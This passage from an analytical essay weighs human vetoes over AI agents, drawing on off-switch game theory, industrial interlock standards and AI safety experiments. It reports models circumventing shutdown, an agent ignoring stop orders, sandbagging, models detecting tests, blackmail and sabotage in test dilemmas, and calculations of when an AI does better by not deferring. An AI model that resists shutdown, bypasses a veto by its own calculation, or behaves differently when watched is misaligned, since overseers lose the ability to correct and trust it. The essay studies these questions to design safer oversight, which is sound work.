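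They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Those judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

A judge who overrules a risk score replaces one forecast with another, and the algorithm has the advantage of a very large number of past cases. Someone who refuses a payment by an AI agent often doesn't need to forecast anything. They may only need to know whether they asked for it, and they know that better than any agent does. So it would be a mistake to conclude that nine people in ten should lose their veto over AI agents.

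The two kinds of decision also differ in how easily a mistake can be undone. A person who wrongly blocks a payment can allow it a minute later, but a judge who wrongly detains someone has already put that person in jail, and one who wrongly releases someone may have endangered others. Neither choice leads to a safe state, so the judge can't reduce the harm by defaulting to one when in doubt.

The study is more relevant when an AI's action depends on a forecast. Suppose a logistics agent reroutes 40 trucks because it expects a road to flood, and a dispatcher vetoes the change because the sky looks clear. The dispatcher may be doing what most of the judges did. A dispatcher who has just spoken to a driver on that road is in a better position to use the veto, like the judges who had useful information of their own.

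It is also hard to get better at either task through practice. If the dispatcher vetoes the new route and the road stays dry, the veto looks wise. But someone who vetoes a harmless action never sees that it would have been harmless, so they may have nothing to learn from.

### Fast military decisions

Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-minute human veto is the wrong safeguard for the most serious decisions. In his example, soldiers have a report linking a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. The color is weak evidence, so an operator looks at how the van moves, when it arrived and what is nearby. Santoro argues that if such cues are reliable enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for a model with extensive data, he sees little reason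 to expect a tired, frightened operator to do better.

He thinks military doctrine and political leaders should settle, before the fighting starts, how to balance the risk of missing a threat against the risk of killing civilians. Operators would not second-guess each shot, but they would still watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in the kinds of target it selected, and step in if it was.

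The Patriot record partly supports this argument. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire, but they accepted the system's classification. But the record also counts against Santoro's solution, because people chose the classification criteria in advance, and those criteria were too broad for the war that followed. An operator who monitors a system for rare, large-scale failures must also keep a long, dull watch, as Anthropic's testers did.

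Santoro's claim concerns an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses" and very little time. Both conditions often hold when a missile is incoming, and holding fire may then be fatal. But if the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, someone can take the time to look for a newer photograph or ask another unit. They don't need to identify the target better than the model does, only to recognize that the evidence is too thin and wait. So Santoro's argument seems strong for defense against fast weapons and much weaker for planned strikes.

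The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows how hard it is to tell afterwards what a human check contributed. The strike, during the war that began in February 2026, killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

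The reported causes would have different implications for the veto. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer who saw only the same file would probably have approved the strike too, with or without AI. If people ignored warnings, someone had the information needed for a veto, but it didn't change the decision. Over-reliance on AI would be automation bias. More than one of these may be true, and it isn't yet clear from the public evidence how much each mattered.

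### Is the person a second check?

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of whether a person catches what a machine misses, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, it would have reached about 90.5%. Six is a small number, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern makes sense, though, because a command that looks harmless to the classifier will often look harmless to a person reading the same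 text.

The testers at least saw the command itself. A supervisor who sees only the agent's description is worse off, because the description will include any mistake in the agent's understanding. At the Mythic Society, the agent apparently believed it was clearing temporary files, so an honest summary would have been wrong. A misaligned AI might also word its description to win approval, and a supervisor could then review every description carefully without ever catching the harmful act.

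The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls a person who defaults to the machine's output "a single point of failure disguised as a dual-verification system". The appearance of a second check can itself be dangerous, because a company that believes a person is checking every action may give its agent more access than it would give an unsupervised one.

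The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied understood their agents mainly through what they could observe and review, and were much less sure about hidden decisions and data use. An independent check needs evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a bank's own record of a payment or a list of affected files from a separate program. If such a program had shown before the deletion in Bengaluru that the cleanup would remove 40,000 files, including the photographs of the inscriptions, the director could have refused without understanding the command.

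## Why would an AI accept a human veto, and when do the models say it should not?

A veto can also fail because the AI does not accept it. Summer Yue's agent ignored three orders to stop, though probably not as part of any plan. A more capable agent could understand such an order and still calculate that it would do better to carry on. It wouldn't need a survival instinct to do this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay on because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

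Researchers have therefore looked for conditions under which an AI would have a reason to let people stop it. Their models are very simple, but they show what the AI's willingness to be stopped depends on.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between one human and one AI. The AI is trying to do what is best for the human but is not sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once without giving the human a chance to object, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off. Being off has a value of 0.

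Suppose the AI estimates a 95% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 5% chance that it is worth −20. Suppose also that the human knows which is true and always chooses correctly.

| The AI's choice | If the action is good (95%) | If it is harmful (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 9.5 |

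Deferring is better than acting by 1, the expected loss the human prevents (5% × 20). The AI loses nothing by deferring, because this human never stops a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the AI's estimates are. It is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could turn out good or bad, so even an AI that is 99.9% sure its action is good gains a little by deferring.

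For an AI to benefit from accepting a human veto, the human's decision has to depend on whether the action is good. Suppose a faulty switch turned the AI off at random 10% of the time. Leaving the switch in place would reduce the value of acting from 8.5 to 7.65, so the AI would do better to disable it. An AI that treats its supervisor's decisions as random interruptions has the same reason to avoid them.

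Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then ask about everything and not know which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the AI's uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and that its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

### How many mistakes the human can make

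Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or harmful. The value of deferring becomes:

9.5 × (1 − e) − 1 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This is higher than 8.5 only if e, the human's error rate, is below about 9.5%. Above that rate, the AI does better by acting without asking. If being off has a value of −5 instead of 0, as it might for an AI that people depend on, the limit falls to 5%, because a mistaken stop does more harm and a correct one prevents less.

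The limit also falls as the AI becomes more confident:

| AI's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Human error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

An AI supervised by someone who is wrong 5% of the time should defer when it is 95% sure, but not when it is 99% sure.

People usually make the two kinds of error, false stops and missed stops, at different rates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a general formula that allows for this. In this example, deferring is worthwhile if 9.5 times the rate of false stops plus the rate of missed stops is less than 1. The participants who reviewed every action in the scripted day missed about 40% of overreaching actions and stopped about 6% of required ones, which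 gives 0.97, so they would have been only just worth asking. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, so an AI in this position should ask them only if they wrongly stopped fewer than about 1.4% of harmless ones.

Mistakes may also be more common when a decision is close. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculated the exact limit for a human who behaves this way. Suppose the AI's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is. The AI should defer if:

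|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Doubling the AI's uncertainty quadruples how good the action can look before the AI should stop asking, while doubling the human's erratic behavior halves that limit.

Sometimes it seems right for an AI not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. But by the same reasoning, an AI would ignore an adult supervisor whose judgment it rated no higher than a toddler's, and that rating could be wrong.

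### Following orders from imperfect people

An AI could try to work out what people want from the orders they give. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if a person sometimes gives a poor order, an AI with an accurate model of that person can do better by acting on its best estimate of their wishes than by following every order. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

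In their simulations, the AI became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the best available orders. This is harmless if the AI's model covers everything the person cares about. If the model leaves something out, the AI disobeys more than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes speed and cost but not noise. If its owner orders it to take a quieter but slower and more expensive route at night, the order can only be a mistake according to that model.

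Including irrelevant factors is much less dangerous. The AI then obeys more often than it needs to, but eventually learns to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues also suggest that the AI obey its first few orders regardless and check whether it would have followed them based on its own model. If not, the model is probably missing something, and the AI should keep obeying. They think AI systems should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but want designers to err on the side of obedience until then.

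### When the AI's model is wrong

The most serious problem for the off-switch game is an AI that is uncertain about the wrong things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the approach behind the off-switch game, in which an AI learns what a person values from what the person does.)

Carey's AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so that the AI values the −50 outcome at +54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it values both outcomes at more than 1. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games. The other games gain at most 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

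Adding a shutdown order doesn't help if the AI decides whether to follow it. The faulty AI is uncertain about what the human wants, as "The Off-Switch Game" recommends. But it considers only possibilities in which the risky action looks good, so the order gives it no reason to stop.

If the designers hard-code the AI to shut down when told, the human can ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI starts on the risky one. The average then rises to 0.9. But this works only if the AI can't avoid the point where the human gives the order. In another version of the game, it can take a different route, and the loss of 50 occurs again. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down fails because even an AI without the error then shuts down instead of doing its job.

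Carey also found a case that Milli and colleagues' check misses. Suppose the AI can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It would appear to predict the human's orders perfectly, but then carry out the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the AI could pass the check and ignore shutdown orders permanently.

Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the AI contains large errors. Safety standards require similar independence for interlocks. The AI would also need to have no incentive to damage or avoid the module, which is not a concern with equipment such as a pressure tank.

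### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows at least as much about the action as the AI. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption and found that an AI may do better by sometimes not deferring, even to a person who reasons perfectly.

In one example, an AI has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a value of 0.

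| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code. The human doesn't make a mistake in either case. The AI bypasses the human because it can't tell the human what it knows about the code when it asks.

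If the AI could tell the human which code it had, the human could make the right choice every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI never loses by deferring if it can pass on everything it has observed. So a permission request that explains what a command will do may help the person decide and also give the AI less reason to bypass them.

But giving the human slightly more information can lead the AI to ask less often. In a version with three operating systems, this happened under the AI's best strategy when the human was given the full version number instead of only its first digit. The average outcome improved from 1 to about 1.33, so the change is not a problem if the AI shares the human's goals, but it would be one for a supervisor who relied on being asked because the AI might not share them.

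An AI may also have other ways to learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that whether an AI defers depends on how accurate its estimates are and what other sources of information it has.

### Reasons to discount a refusal

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a little human error can remove an AI's reason to defer. In one example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. Asking loses this advantage if more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, perhaps because of a noisy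 connection, a lie or self-deception.

Suppose 2% of answers are misleading, and Alice says no. Rob should now estimate an 84% chance that Alice doesn't want the hotel. It should still book, because the average loss if she doesn't want it is only 5, while the average gain if she does is 45. Rob has updated its estimate correctly, but the refusal doesn't change what it does.

The stakes are small here, but Neth applies the same reasoning to an AI whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI was confident enough that people would approve, it would go ahead without asking.

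The original result also assumes that the AI maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An AI designed to give extra weight to the worst case might avoid information that could mislead it, and no real computer can always update perfectly. Neth's broader objection is that designers would have to give the AI sensible starting beliefs, which is probably as hard as specifying what people want, the task the off-switch game was meant to spare them.

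People can also look less reliable than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider choices between options that a person can't rank because each is better in a different way. Someone choosing between a cheaper apartment and a quieter one might pick the cheaper one on Monday and the quieter one on Friday. An AI that learned from those answers could mistake the change for poor judgment and defer to that person less. Developers often train language models on choices like this, where people must pick one option. Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting people say that neither is better.

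They also ran 1,000 simulations of an AI learning a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. When the AI used only its best estimate, deferring was never its best option. When it also kept track of its uncertainty, it sometimes deferred. So an AI may need to represent its own uncertainty to calculate that it should defer, though uncertainty alone isn't enough.

### Several agents at once

Agents that would each defer when working alone may not defer when working together. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a firm with two AI agents, each in charge of one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, though both estimates are very uncertain. If both campaigns run, they share one budget.

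Each agent would ask the manager first if the other were off, because asking is worth 0.49 and launching at once is worth 0.48. When both are on, both launch without asking, because the manager might otherwise allow only the other agent's campaign, which each expects to lose money. By the agents' own estimates, both launching is worth −0.10 to one and 0.10 to the other, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had asked.

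If the effects of the two campaigns simply added up, the agents would still defer, and so would any number of agents. But effects seldom simply add up when tasks share a budget, a database or a customer. A company that tests each agent separately could conclude that they all accept a veto, then find that they bypass it when they run together.

### The case for accepting a stop unconditionally

An AI that calculates when to defer has to estimate how good its action is and how reliable the human is. Both estimates may be reasonable when the AI is working properly, but the veto exists mainly for when it isn't, and the estimates may then be wrong in a way that makes the veto look unnecessary.

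In the earlier example, the AI thinks an action has a 95% chance of being good. If the human gives the wrong answer 15% of the time, the AI should not defer by its own calculation, because deferring would reduce the expected value from 8.5 to about 7.9 if its estimate is right. But if a fault has made the AI overconfident and half of its actions are actually harmful, acting has an expected value of −5, compared with 2.75 for deferring.

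The AI can't tell which situation it is in, so its designers have to choose one policy for both. Always deferring is better if the chance of such a fault is above about 7%. If harmful actions in the faulty case do 1,000 units of harm instead of 20, that threshold falls to about 1 in 740. The AI could include the chance of a fault in its calculation, but an AI that is wrong about what people want may also be wrong about how likely it is to be wrong.

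This is the main argument for making an AI accept a stop order unconditionally. The AI would stop whenever an authorized person told it to, without first judging whether the order was wise, just as the valve on a pressure tank closes unconditionally. Some developers now ask for something close to this in their written rules.

Accepting a human veto is harder to build into an AI that plans ahead. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under certain assumptions, an AI will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to do better when nobody presses it, and will try to get the button pressed if it expects to do better when someone does. The AI therefore has to obey the button and also not interfere with it or with the people who might press it.

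One possible solution is to give a shutdown order absolute priority. If the AI loses 100 points for ignoring the order, it will still do so whenever the task is worth more than 100. Benavoli and colleagues propose a ranking in which no success at the task can make up for evading a shutdown order. The priority would depend on what the human had said, so the AI would have no reason to shut down when nobody had asked it to. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a related proposal by Nayebi, which does not require the AI to be uncertain about people's preferences.

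*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also aims to avoid relying on the AI's good intentions. It points out that the off-switch game assumes an AI that is already trying to do what people want, and that nobody knows how to guarantee this. It offers a method that designers could apply to an AI with any goal. This seems the right aim for a safeguard against misaligned AI, since an AI with the wrong goals may not care what a human's refusal reveals about what people want.

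### Would a sensible AI stop anyway?

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as serious as this suggests. A person's request to stop is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an AI that cares at all about people's wishes would take the request into account. An AI might want to keep running in general and still stop when asked, which Thorstad compares to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

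This argument is strongest when the warning is emphatic and the danger is extreme. An AI would have to be very confused, or care very little about people, to continue after its supervisors told it that it was about to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad argues that those who expect an AI to do this need to show why it is likely. But a shutdown mechanism can be worth having even if such behaviour is unlikely, and Rob's hotel booking shows that an AI can take a refusal seriously and still go ahead.

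Experiments have not settled whether an AI will accept a human veto. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of math problems and were then told that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

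A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The models may simply have been trying to finish their task, which was harmless, and newer models have since replaced all three that resisted. The results are weak evidence that an AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. But they show that whether a model stopped could depend on the wording of its instructions, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the model's interpretation.

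Making an AI easier to stop can make it less useful. Thorstad discusses a method that trains agents to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. For example, an agent in a simple grid can collect coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays its shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. The neutral agent chooses between the short and long runs at random, no matter how many coins the longer run offers. This could greatly reduce the usefulness of an agent that sometimes needs more time to finish its work.

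### Mistaken and malicious stops

The strongest objection to having an AI accept every human veto is that it would obey mistaken ones. It would also obey a thief who had stolen an operator's password, or an employee who wanted to sabotage the company. On a power grid like the one Critch and Krueger imagine, stopping the AI could itself be an attack.

The damage is still more limited than if the AI obeyed every order. Someone who can only stop an AI can't use it to transfer money or write malicious code. They can only cause the harm that comes from its being off, which the organization can reduce by keeping other controls ready. Milli and colleagues considered orders of every kind, including orders to act, so their case for disobedience is weaker when the order is only to stop.

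The AI would also have to recognize who is allowed to stop it. The car with a toddler on board can ignore the toddler and still obey the parent or the company that operates it. Checking a password is much easier than judging whether an order is wise, and a separate program can do it. Stolen passwords would still be a danger, which is another reason to require two people's approval for the most harmful kinds of shutdown. People would set that requirement in advance, so the AI would not have to decide during an emergency whether its supervisor deserved to be obeyed.

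An AI can accept a stop unconditionally without cutting the power at once. A car, for example, can pull over first if its designers have chosen that way of stopping and set a time limit for it.

The AI could still be allowed to object. An AI that controls a power grid might warn that stopping it will cut off 40,000 homes and ask the operator to confirm. If the operator didn't know this, the warning could prevent a serious mistake. But a misaligned AI could also object in order to talk the operator out of a justified stop, so it would be safer to have a separate program produce the warning, and to stop the AI if the operator doesn't answer.

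## When does deferring to automation stop being the safe default?

Operators have good reason to leave an interlock alone, because engineers know before anyone needs it what it does, how it can break and roughly how often it will fail. People seldom know this much about an AI agent, even one that has behaved well for months.

### How interlocks earned their trust

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. Its guidance on protective systems in chemical plants favors simple over complex technology and, like the standards, calls for these systems to be independent of the plant's ordinary controls. It also recommends equipment that moves to the safe position when something breaks. For example, compressed air can hold a valve open against a spring, which closes the valve if the air supply fails.

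Engineers then estimate how often the protection will fail when the plant needs it. They call each such occasion a demand. For protection that acts no more than about once a year, IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Chance of failing on a demand | Demands in a row without failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | About 300 |
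| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column, which is not part of the standard, shows how many consecutive successes would give 95% confidence that a system reaches the level, if the demands are independent and resemble real emergencies. A system that fails each demand with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of handling n demands in a row, and this falls to 5% when n is about 3/p.

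No plant can wait for 3,000 emergencies, so engineers estimate reliability from what they know about the parts. Suppose a shutdown valve sticks about once in 50 years, and only a test reveals it. With yearly tests, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time. With a test every ten years, it is out of action about 9% of the time. HSE's rule of thumb is to test a safety system about ten times as often as it is likely to fail or be needed, under the conditions of a real emergency where possible.

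HSE typically assumes that an operator who must respond to an alarm will fail one time in ten, or one time in 100 if the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. So an operator who blocks a level 2 interlock and promises to watch the gauge instead is replacing a device that fails at most one time in 100 with a person who probably fails one time in ten.

### How an AI agent compares

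HSE treats a plant's ordinary control system as a possible cause of accidents, not as protection against them. Unless engineers build it to the standard for safety systems, they may not claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Three Mile Island was a reason to trust the emergency cooling, but not the relief valve that had stuck open. An AI agent that runs a warehouse or pays invoices is like the control system, and a person who vetoes its actions is like the interlock.

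Most agents have almost none of the properties that make an interlock trustworthy. They do many different jobs, often through the same accounts and files that people want to protect. Their actions can move a system toward or away from its safe state. Developers test agents, often far more than any plant tests a valve, but those tests don't give a failure rate for jobs nobody thought to test.

Some AI systems are much closer to an interlock. The classifier in Claude Code has one function, works separately from the agent, and can only block a command. Its failure rate has also been measured, so it can be compared with an interlock's. In Anthropic's experiment, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which would put it just outside level 1. The comparison is rough because those commands were a test set.

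ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains that the usual safety methods are hard to apply to machine learning because it is difficult to say why a learned function behaves as it does, or to guarantee its performance. The problem is smaller where a known scientific relationship connects the inputs to the outputs, as it might for a model that predicts a motor's temperature from its current. Engineers have no such relationship for predicting how a language model will respond to an unusual email.

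The older rules are stricter. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software requirements recommends against AI above level 1 and is neutral about it at level 1, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. That edition was written long before today's agents, so it does not assess them. But anyone who wants an agent to receive the same deference as a level 3 interlock would need some other way to show that the agent deserves it.

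### Why a good record can mislead

Ron Bell, an engineer at HSE who chaired an international working group on functional safety, separates random failures from systematic ones. A valve wearing out is a random failure. A systematic failure comes from a mistake, such as a specification that overlooks some combination of inputs, and it happens whenever that combination occurs. A backup does little to prevent a systematic failure, because two computers built to the same faulty specification fail together.

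Tests can miss a systematic fault if they never include its trigger, and a misaligned AI might misbehave only when it isn't being tested. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. More laboratory tests would have added to the false evidence that the cars were clean. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust on the road.

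Suppose a company thinks a new AI has a 50% chance of being reliable, a 45% chance of being careless and a 5% chance of being misaligned. A reliable AI never fails. A careless one fails 10% of the time, in tests and in real work. A misaligned one passes every test, because it recognizes them all, but always fails in serious real cases. Before any testing, the chance of failure in a serious case is 4.5% from carelessness plus 5% from misalignment, or 9.5%.

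After the AI passes 100 tests, the company can practically rule out carelessness. But the chance that the AI is misaligned has risen from 5% to about 9%, because a misaligned AI was certain to pass too. The chance of failure in a serious case is therefore about 9%, and ten thousand more tests of the same kind would not change that.

Making the tests harder to recognize would help a great deal. If the misaligned AI mistook just one test in 100 for real work, and misbehaved each time, 500 tests would have a better than 99% chance of exposing it. So the number of tests may matter less than whether the AI can distinguish them from real work.

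Some models can tell when they are being tested. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% misaligned on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had realized it was being tested. The score was therefore poor evidence that the model would behave well, though this doesn't show that it would have behaved badly if it hadn't recognized the test.

An AI could also hide what it can do by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The research group FAR.AI summarizes an experiment on this in *All Publications*. Auditors who studied the models' behavior, or used simple methods to look inside them, could not consistently distinguish sandbagging from genuine poor performance. Further training, however, reliably brought back the hidden ability.

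Another way to check on an AI is to read its written reasoning, but this too may be getting less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

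### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet. If training on some situations reliably produced good behavior in all the others, a model's test record would be much stronger evidence of how it will behave in new ones. Research on whether this happens has had mixed results.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers gave older Claude models fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to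 about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the AI in these conversations was not the one tempted to misbehave. The model also did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later training.

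Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score without improving the results of separate audits. After such training, the developer can no longer rely on the test to find the problem. Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

The model's behavior also depended on things that should not have mattered, whereas a shutdown valve is equally reliable whatever its label. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to misbehave if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

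Other work from 2026 adds to both sides:

- Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to expose problems, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.
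- OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports mostly negative results. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to vanish once the model learned to reason at length. Documents about aligned AI made no substantial difference to more realistic tests.
- Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models could receive identical alignment training and still end up with different values, depending on documents they had read earlier.

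OpenAI used different documents and a different model from Kutasov and colleagues, so both sets of results may be right. The finding by Li and colleagues seems the biggest problem for anyone hoping to certify an AI, because it means that even a complete record of the final stage of training would not be enough to establish what the model learned during that stage.

In December 2026, seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts, both from Anthropic, are compatible. Some methods generalize surprisingly well, but nobody can yet predict reliably which ones will, or how far. Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Some models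 have also resisted shutdown in tests, so it is unwise to assume that an AI will accept correction where its training falls short.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) considered most current models fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Even a small chance of misalignment can justify a veto if the possible harm is large.

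### Conditions for deferring

Whether to defer depends on the decision as well as the system. Deferring is safest when the automation signals a stop. Suppose an AI in a warehouse holds back a drum of solvent because the label and the shipping papers disagree. The staff should leave the drum where it is until someone has checked it. If the AI decides to ship the drum despite the mismatch, a worker who is only slightly uneasy should be able to stop it. This rule doesn't help when people can't tell which action is protective, as on the 737 MAX.

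Reversibility affects how much harm a mistake does. Suppose an agent that tidies a company's files chooses the wrong ones 2% of the time, and that a needless stop causes a loss of 1. If the agent moves files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, a mistake might cause a loss of 5, so stopping is worthwhile only above a 17% chance of error, and the company can let the agent carry on. If the agent erases the files permanently and a mistake causes a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the same agent should ask first.

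Whether deferring is safe also depends on how people know the system is reliable. Imagine two AI systems that check prescriptions for dangerous doses, each with 30,000 correct answers. The first worked in the hospital where it will be used, alongside pharmacists who checked every prescription themselves. The second answered questions written by its developer. The first record is much better evidence, because the cases were real and someone other than the AI knew the right answers. Even so, it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a drug introduced last week.

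A person's judgment deserves more weight when it rests on information from a source other than the automation. Suppose an AI that manages a building wants to restart an elevator after a fault. A manager who sees only the AI's status screen can add little to its decision, except by refusing to restart until someone checks. But if a technician is on the phone from the elevator shaft, the manager may know something the AI doesn't. The manager might even be right to override a stop, for instance if the technician can see that the sensor keeping the elevator stopped has come loose.

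The quality of that information matters too. HSE advises plants to measure the flow of cooling water rather than check whether the pump is running, and to measure the force on a stirrer, since the shaft keeps turning even if its blades have fallen off. Similarly, someone supervising an AI that reports having backed up a database should try to restore a file from the backup, because a message confirming that the backup program ran is much weaker evidence.

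### When there is no time for a veto

The remaining condition is the time available to act, which can outweigh the others. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a child in the road will travel about 21 meters before touching the brake, so it would make no sense for automatic emergency braking to wait for the driver's approval. At Überlingen, the two crews and the controller had only about half a minute to agree on a plan.

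People can still have a say in such cases, but they have to do so earlier, by deciding whether a car should have automatic braking, what should trigger it and how hard it should brake. This works because automatic braking resembles an interlock. It has a narrow function that engineers can test thousands of times on a track, and braking needlessly is usually safer than failing to brake, although it can cause a rear-end crash on a highway.

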